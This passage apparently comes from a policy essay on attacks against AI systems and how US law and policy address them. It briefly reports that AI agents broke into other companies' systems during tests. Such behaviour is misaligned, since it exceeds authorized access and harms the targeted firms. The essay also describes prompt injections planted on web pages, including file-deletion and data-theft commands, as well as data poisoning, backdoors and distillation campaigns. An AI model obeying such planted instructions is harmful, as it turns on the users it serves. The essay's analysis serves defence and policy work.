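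Lohn and Hoffman inferred that publishing exploits is less risky for machine learning than for ordinary software, because an unreliable exploit is of little use to an attacker. This inference fails when an attacker needs only one success. Suppose someone plants an instruction on a web page and 100 AI agents read it. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of following it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. An exploit too unreliable to hide a missile launcher could therefore be good enough to steal data. Publication is also riskier when many people use the same model, since an exploit that works against one of them may work against the rest.

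### The public record in 2022

Musser and colleagues checked three public records in September 2022 and found very few real attacks. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. Only one of its 15 case studies at the time was an attack outside the laboratory of a type researchers usually study. This was the poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, where users taught it to write racist messages.

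The AI Incident Database, a collection of public reports of AI failures, had four incidents labelled as deliberate. One was a clear case of data poisoning, which affected image search results for "Jewish baby stroller". The others were a 2010 stock market crash that may not have been intentional, a blockchain incident and a deepfake that its makers had released as a warning about the technology. Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in the CVE catalogue for a flaw in a machine learning model. The flaw let an attacker copy the security company Proofpoint's spam filter through model extraction and use the copy to find messages that the filter would let through.

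Musser and colleagues suspected that these numbers were too low and described ATLAS as probably a severe undercount. Academics, security companies and firms' own test teams had found most of the known flaws. Nobody kept a standard inventory of models and datasets, so nobody could tell how many vulnerable systems were in use. Detecting an attack on a model can require machine learning skills that many security teams lack. Companies also had reasons to keep quiet about flaws in AI, which attract unusual attention, and some might have preferred not to look for them at all.

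The low counts are only weak evidence that attacks were rare, since an undetected attack leaves no record, but they are not evidence of many hidden attacks either. The workshop's participants expected attacks to be most common where criminals could make money or governments could gain a strategic advantage. This prediction is more specific than the one Lohn made in 2020.

Musser and colleagues also criticised the research. By some counts, adversarial machine learning made up less than 1 percent of academic work on AI, and much of it dealt with adversarial examples. Many of those studies assumed that an attacker could set individual pixels in the input. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot do this, because the camera, the distance and the light affect the pixels that reach the model.

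### Managing the risk without robust models

If real attacks are rare, a robust model may not be worth its price. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this argument with a simple cost model. A normal model has accuracy $A$, a robust one has accuracy $A - z$, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model does equally well on attacks and ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

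$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z$$

The left side is the normal model's error rate and the right side is the robust model's. The equation simplifies to $z = Ap$. If the normal model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using, before counting the extra cost of training it.

Few robust models came close to that standard. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, adversarial training lowered one network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 78.91 to 62.32 percent. By this formula, the training would be worthwhile only if attacks made up at least 21 percent of inputs. Because the adversarially trained network still misclassified most attacked pictures, the actual threshold would be closer to 30 percent.

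The result changes when a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. In the 95 percent example, if falling for an attack does ten times as much harm, the robust model can be about 8.7 percentage points less accurate and still cause no more total harm than the standard model. Raff and colleagues therefore make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. CSET wrote mainly about national security, so it disagrees with Raff and colleagues less than their paper's title suggests. Lohn also expected protection to come mostly from the system around the model.

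Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most from ATLAS, and judged that ordinary measures could have reduced the risk in most of them. In one, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face recognition check, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Registering users in person and issuing them cryptographic keys would have been safer than relying on face recognition. Cylance's antivirus product was an exception because anyone could buy it and study its model at leisure, so a more robust model was one of the few useful remedies.

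The review left out the chatbot Tay because people had manipulated it without using an algorithm. That rule is sensible for deciding whether a company needs a robust model, but it is a poor way to measure danger because it would also exclude prompt injections that people write by hand.

Later evidence has weakened two other judgements in the paper. Raff and colleagues called poisoning unrealistic, partly because an attacker who had to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. Souly and colleagues later poisoned a language model with only 250 documents. Raff and colleagues also doubted that anyone would steal a model through its answers when they could build their own. Accusations that Chinese companies have done this make that doubt much harder to maintain.

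### Attacks on record in 2025 and 2026

The number of ATLAS case studies has grown from 15 in 2022 to 57, according to EC-Council, which certifies security specialists. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped add more than 20 of them, so the growth partly reflects a greater effort to collect cases. The total is not a count of malicious attacks, because ATLAS also includes researchers' demonstrations. MITRE has added a filter that helps users separate emerging threats from mature ones.

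The newer entries focus much more on AI agents, which can use tools and act with little supervision. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques for taking passwords from an agent's configuration and sending out stolen data through the agent's own tools. In February 2026, Sundar (2026) presented MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent act on a user's computer. According to the online guide *MITRE ATLAS*, the investigation covers exposed control interfaces and the vulnerability CVE-2026-25253.

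An exposed control interface, like the flaw in Cursor's programming assistant, is a weakness in the software around a model. Such cases support the workshop's view that existing security processes can cover AI products, but they do not confirm Lohn's prediction about attacks on models themselves. The single CVE entry from 2022 concerned a flaw in a model, so a count of CVE entries for AI products would not be comparable with it.

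Prompt injection provides a more direct test. In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a search for planted instructions on the public web. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. They searched for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI", then used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page. People checked the results because most of the initial matches came from articles about prompt injection.

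Most of the instructions Google found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. One page was designed to direct agents to another that would send them an endless stream of text, which is an attack on availability. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and several sites contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google considered the deletion command it examined unlikely to work, and found no significant number of advanced attacks. However, detections in the malicious category rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no totals, so the rise could represent many pages or only a few.

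The scan counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. It excluded most social media, could miss unusually worded ones and did not cover private email, where an attacker can choose the victim. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports real cases of web-based prompt injection.

These findings partly support Lohn's prediction. People plant attacks where it takes almost no effort, and the number is rising. But the attacks are crude sentences, not the calculated pixel changes that the 2020 report used to show how exposed models are. The findings also lend some support to Lohn and Hoffman's view of publication, because Google saw few signs that attackers were using the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. The scan could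 not test the warning in *Poison in the Well* that government hackers would corrupt shared datasets and models, since a backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears.

### The dispute over distillation

The largest alleged attacks on AI models involve copying their abilities. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distil their own large models into small ones that perform almost as well, so the dispute over distilling a rival's model is more about permission and access than technique. Model extraction aims to reproduce one particular model, whereas a company that distils a rival's model may want only some of its abilities, such as programming, and may combine its outputs with training data from many other sources.

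In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Just Security, Anthropic said the companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. That total is far above the few thousand queries that Lohn had thought were enough for some models.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to avoid regional restrictions, and switched to another access route when one was blocked.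 The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but describe these campaigns as malicious and central to the companies' AI development.

The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, saying that Beijing values the protection of intellectual property, TechRadar reports. Part of the agencies' account is also hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3, so it could have contributed only to later versions. The discrepancy does not refute the broader accusation, which fits what Anthropic and OpenAI reported separately, but the list is a poor guide to how much the original R1 relied on American models.

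If the accusations are broadly right, the workshop was right to expect attackers to seek money and strategic advantage, and *Hacking AI* was right to warn that attackers can take something valuable from a model just by observing its answers. But Lohn thought the greater danger of a copied model was that it would help attackers design other attacks, while the agencies are mainly concerned that Chinese companies can build competitive models faster and more cheaply.

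In 2020, Lohn described two countermeasures, limiting how often customers could use a model and making its answers less accurate, and warned that both could hurt the owner's business. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more selective version, in which companies watch for unusual patterns of use and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as such methods improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Selective countermeasures spare most customers, but a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would receive worse answers without knowing it.

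## What the law covers and what the reports ask governments to do

A company that cannot stop an attack by technical means can turn to the courts. The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Musser and colleagues found it a poor fit for many attacks on machine learning.

### Hacking without a break-in

Many of the CFAA's provisions apply only to someone who accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they have. These provisions may not cover someone who alters a road sign to fool a self-driving car, since that person doesn't access the car's computer. They also may not cover someone who copies a model by sending it queries, since that person may be a paying customer who is allowed to use it.

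Another provision makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization by knowingly sending a program, information, code or a command. An employee who is allowed to use a computer can still violate this provision by damaging it without authorization. The law defines damage broadly to include corrupting data or software as well as making a system unavailable. But the provision does little against attacks on confidentiality, because copying a secret leaves the original intact.

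In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA's provisions on access. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work, and the Court held that this did not violate the CFAA. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that people exceed their authorized access when they take information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to see. A customer who breaks a chatbot's terms of service by using its answers to train a rival model therefore probably does not violate the CFAA's access provisions.

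Such a customer may still have breached a contract. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that hiQ had not violated the CFAA by collecting publicly available data from LinkedIn. A lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. AI companies could seek a similar remedy for model extraction, but it would be harder to enforce against a foreign company that buys access through resellers, as US agencies allege some Chinese companies have done.

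The CFAA has also worried researchers who probe systems to report flaws. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its lawyers to decline prosecution when the evidence shows a person was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not change the law, which also lets private parties sue. Companies can reduce the remaining risk by publishing disclosure policies that authorize outsiders to test their products.

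### The argument against a new hacking law

Musser and colleagues advised against any new law to punish attacks on AI systems (recommendation 3.2). They expected such a law to be too broad, a complaint critics had long made about the CFAA. For example, a ban on deliberately confusing a machine learning system could apply to a protester who wears a mask in front of a camera. They also thought other laws already covered most malicious attacks, and preferred to see how the courts handled them.

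If an altered stop sign puts people in danger, prosecutors can charge the attacker with a form of endangerment, whether or not the CFAA applies. If an attack on a model causes financial loss, prosecutors may be able to charge wire fraud, which covers more conduct than the CFAA.

Whether the law covers data poisoning depends on how the attacker delivers the poisoned data. Breaking into a database is ordinary hacking. An employee who mislabels pictures of fighter jets has permission to edit the data, but may have damaged it without authorization. The hardest case is an attacker who posts 250 poisoned documents on a personal website and waits for an AI developer's software to collect them. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that posting the documents counts as sending them to the developer, and that a model with a backdoor counts as damaged. A wire fraud charge would not work if the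 attacker wanted sabotage rather than money.

A prompt injection that makes an AI assistant forward its user's email to a stranger is even harder to classify under the law. Anyone may send the user a message, and the assistant has permission to read the inbox, so it is unclear whether the attacker has "accessed" the inbox.

The Ninth Circuit considered a related question in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and a lower court had temporarily barred them from it. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. It reasoned that the assistant was a tool and the user was accessing Amazon's computers, because the user's browser communicated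 with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did.

The user in that case gave the assistant its task and ran the browser. In a prompt injection, the attacker gives the instruction but the victim's software opens the mailbox. A defence lawyer could argue that the attacker never communicated with the mail server. A prosecutor could reply that the attacker used the assistant as a tool, much as hackers use malware that runs on a victim's computer. The provision on damage would apply more easily if the injected instruction made the assistant delete the emails instead of copying them. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and private messages may be neither.

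The court said that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", so the ruling does not settle the email case. But it supports the concern about overbreadth raised at the workshop, because the judges feared that a wider reading could criminalize people simply for using an AI browser. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief with the court, called the outcome correct.

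Some attacks may fall outside all these laws. Membership inference, for example, could reveal that someone was a patient at a clinic but involve no break-in, damage, fraud or physical danger. Musser and colleagues give examples of other laws that apply, but these examples involve injury or financial loss, so they do not show that existing law covers attacks on privacy.

### Prompt injection in court

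The workshop advised waiting for the courts, but they have so far provided few answers. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI platform for medical information, sued its competitor Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks to obtain trade secrets, and claimed a violation of the CFAA. The alleged attacks targeted the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Because the alleged attacker was also the user, they were closer to jailbreaks than to instructions hidden in someone else's email.

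Pathway argued that it had obtained nothing secret and that questioning a public interface was lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra. The court never had to choose between these accounts, because OpenEvidence dropped the suit after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence then settled a similar suit against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025), and its dispute with Doximity also ended in a settlement (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). The cases ended without a final judgment on whether a crafted prompt can violate the CFAA. Even a judgment against Pathway might have rested on the stolen credentials instead of the prompts.

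In 2026, a judge punished a prompt injection without using hacking law. A man suing the New York Bariatric Group hid instructions in a court filing, in white three-point type, telling any AI that read it to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file documents electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court* (2026) describes the penalty as probably the first of its kind in the US. The case fits the workshop's view that some attacks on AI can be punished under existing rules.

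Most of the recent pressure for new legislation comes from attacks carried out by AI. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Many lawyers doubted that this violated the CFAA, because the law requires intentional access and no person had decided to break in (Techdirt, *Ninth Circuit*, 2026). *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are also considering whether Federal Trade Commission rules could make the companies liable. A new law on attacks by AI would not contradict the workshop's advice, which concerned people who attack AI systems.

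### What builders and deployers owe

The US has no general law that requires most companies to secure their computer systems. Musser and colleagues describe a patchwork of federal and state rules for health data, financial information, critical infrastructure and software that the federal government buys. Elsewhere, a victim may have to sue, and several obstacles stand in the way:

- For a negligence claim, the victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, which courts may not accept.
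- Under the economic loss rule, a victim generally cannot recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim.
- Sellers often disclaim warranties in their contracts.
- In federal court, the victim must first show a concrete injury, which is difficult if stolen data has not yet been misused.

Courts therefore almost never decide whether a company's security was good enough. Without those rulings, even makers of ordinary software have little guidance on what the law requires, and AI developers have even less.

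The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has filled part of this gap. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and has treated failing to take reasonable care of customers' data as unfair. Musser and colleagues thought the same reasoning could apply to a company that deploys a vulnerable AI system, especially if the weakness is common to all machine learning models and the company could have foreseen it. A company that advertises its model as robust despite foreseeable flaws could face a charge of deception.

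The FTC's authority over unfair security practices is less certain. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2015, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham. In 2018, in a case against the medical laboratory LabMD, another appeals court assumed it without ruling on it, and threw out the FTC's order because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do. That requirement could be a particular problem for AI, since the FTC would have to name specific measures when researchers know of no complete defence. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress to make rules on some questions of great economic importance. Musser and colleagues warned that courts might apply this reasoning to the FTC's enforcement cases too. Deception cases are safer because the FTC only has to compare what a company promised with what it delivered.

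The FTC has since begun to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation could test whether the FTC's general powers extend to AI security, though a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing.

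The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, and the draft that Musser and colleagues quoted already mentioned data poisoning and adversarial examples. Companies do not have to comply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

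### The workshop's other recommendations

Musser and colleagues wanted US agencies to explain how their existing powers apply to AI security and set minimum standards (3.1). A 2019 executive order had told agencies to document their authority over AI, but many did not respond or gave superficial answers. Dempsey (2021) had argued in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that cybersecurity policies should already cover AI models because they are software, but that many people will not realise this unless the policies mention AI. Dempsey therefore wanted agencies to name AI explicitly until everyone took its inclusion for granted.

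Agencies have partly done this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a detailed classification of attacks and mitigations, and expanded the document's coverage of generative AI in 2025. In 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended specific countermeasures against distillation. These documents are far more concrete than the guidance that Musser and colleagues called vague, but they are advisory and do not set the minimum standards that workshop participants wanted.

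The workshop also asked organisations that use AI to share information about attacks (2.1). Participants from companies and government wanted regular exchanges but had no trusted forum for them. The AI Incident Database was unsuitable because it relies on public reports, and a company may want to warn others in confidence. Two schemes have since addressed this need, though both depend on companies noticing attacks and choosing to report them. MITRE started one in 2024 that lets companies exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. In 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks with the government.

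Security also has to be part of development from the start (2.2), because some choices are hard to reverse. For example, a model trained on images resized with an insecure setting may need substantial retraining before it works well with a safer one. Musser and colleagues wanted specialists in adversarial machine learning involved at every stage, so that product teams would not leave security to a separate group.

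They asked for transparency about high-risk systems, such as those that influence decisions about housing, credit, jobs or health care (2.3). People should know when such a system influences a decision about them. Many participants also wanted developers to disclose important trade-offs, such as accuracy given up for security. The reasoning is that if every model has flaws that nobody can fully remove, the people affected need enough information to challenge a bad decision. Participants disagreed about how much to disclose, and many opposed publishing every vulnerability, since details of a defence can help an attacker.

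The last three recommendations concern research. Musser and colleagues wanted machine learning researchers to work with cybersecurity specialists on more realistic attacks (4.1). They also wanted public money for free security tools (4.2), because companies may invest too little in security. One participant said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while "adding defenses can take hundreds".

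Finally, governments should provide test beds or support audits (4.3), because general standards cannot show whether a particular model is secure. The workshop's example was NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, a voluntary programme that developers can use to look for bias. A government could choose a few high-risk uses of AI, build similar tests for attacks and track the results over time. In 2024, NIST took a step towards this recommendation and the previous one by releasing Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks affect a model's performance. Developers still have to run the tests themselves, so Dioptra does not give the government the regular information about the security of deployed products that the workshop had in mind.

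### Securing the shared resources

In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn addressed defence and intelligence agencies more directly. He recommended that they list the datasets, models and code libraries that critical systems use most, and that the government keep trusted copies in a separate repository. Each copy would have a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Machine learning libraries generally did not check fingerprints in 2021. Those that did often used MD5, which researchers had broken 15 years earlier, so an attacker could make a harmless file and a malicious one with the same fingerprint.

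A sound fingerprint would stop someone from swapping a file during a download but would not reveal a backdoor already in the model when the repository accepted it, so the repository would also need to test what it stored. Lohn therefore recommended competitions to find better ways of detecting poisoned models. The only one he had found was TrojAI, run by a US intelligence research agency, and it used only the simplest image models. *AI Data Security*, published in 2025 by the NSA, CISA and other agencies, advised organisations to track where their data comes from and to verify it with digital signatures and fingerprints. It takes the same approach as Lohn's proposal but leaves the checking to each organisation.

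Lohn also wanted the NSA, CISA and US Cyber Command to consider forming machine learning red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. Adding data scientists to existing teams would not be enough, because they would have to learn how real attackers behave and would still need experienced hackers to carry out the attacks. Other recommendations included grants for securing shared code, and having staff across government who understood the risks to the machine learning supply chain.

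The advice was to keep foreign rivals on American platforms. After US sanctions forced the code-sharing site GitHub to restrict access in some countries, China began building alternatives. Lohn feared that developers might come to depend on sites the US could not trust, as had happened with computer chips. The dispute over distillation creates pressure for the opposite policy, because American companies now want to keep some Chinese developers away from their models. The US can pursue both aims by leaving shared code and data open while companies restrict access to their commercial models, but broad sanctions would make that harder.

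### Restraint in attacking rivals' systems

The US could use these attacks itself. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn accepts that the benefits could be large. The military could make an enemy weapon misidentify its targets or send an autonomous vehicle off course. Intelligence agencies could steal models and learn about the data behind them. The threat of such attacks might discourage rivals from fielding dangerous AI weapons.

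Lohn nevertheless concludes that the drawbacks often outweigh the benefits. The US is among the countries that gain most from AI, so it has the most to lose if attacks on AI become normal. Restraint could also help the government win the support of AI experts it wants to recruit. Even if countries attack each other's military AI in wartime, they could agree to spare civilian systems and critical infrastructure. *Poison in the Well* suggests starting with the datasets and models for self-driving cars, since sabotaging them would mainly endanger civilians. Declaring them off limits might deter some attacks and would help justify a forceful response to others.

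The argument is strongest for these civilian resources, because many countries use them and an attacker could harm its own citizens. It is weaker for military systems. Lohn admits that rivals will decide for themselves whether to hold back, and the country with the most to lose has a reason to hold back only if doing so makes others more likely to follow. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a backdoor can stay hidden for years and may look like an accident when found.

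Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, gives another reason for restraint, which applies even to spying. If countries come to rely on machine learning to defend their networks, an attacker who wants to deceive such a defence reliably will need to know how it works. The best way to find out may be to break in early and steal the model or its training data. The attacker could also plant a weakness during development. In one experiment Hoffman cites, researchers altered 1 percent of a malware detector's training data, and malware carrying a hidden mark then got past the detector 97 percent of the time.

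Defenders have a similar reason to break in. They cannot prepare a model for every possible deception, so they may want to find out which one a particular enemy plans to use. A high detection rate gives little protection against an enemy who can keep trying. If a system catches 99 percent of attempts, an enemy who makes 500 independent attempts still has a better than 99 percent chance of getting at least one through.

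The victim of a break-in cannot easily tell whether the intruder is preparing an attack or only trying to defend against one. The victim may respond with its own intrusions, which look just as threatening to the other side. In a crisis, a country might also use a prepared attack early because it fears the enemy will retrain its model and make the attack useless.

Hoffman presents this as a worst case, which depends on machine learning becoming central to cyber defence while remaining easy to deceive. Countries have rarely answered cyber operations with force, and the time needed to prepare an attack on an unfamiliar model could slow escalation. But better defences would not remove the danger, because if finished models became hard to fool, attackers would have more reason to sabotage them during development. Hoffman therefore recommends that rival governments explain their intentions to each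 other and explore mutual limits on the most destabilising operations. Limits on sabotage would be easier to agree on than limits on espionage, because both sides would regard espionage as necessary for their own defence.
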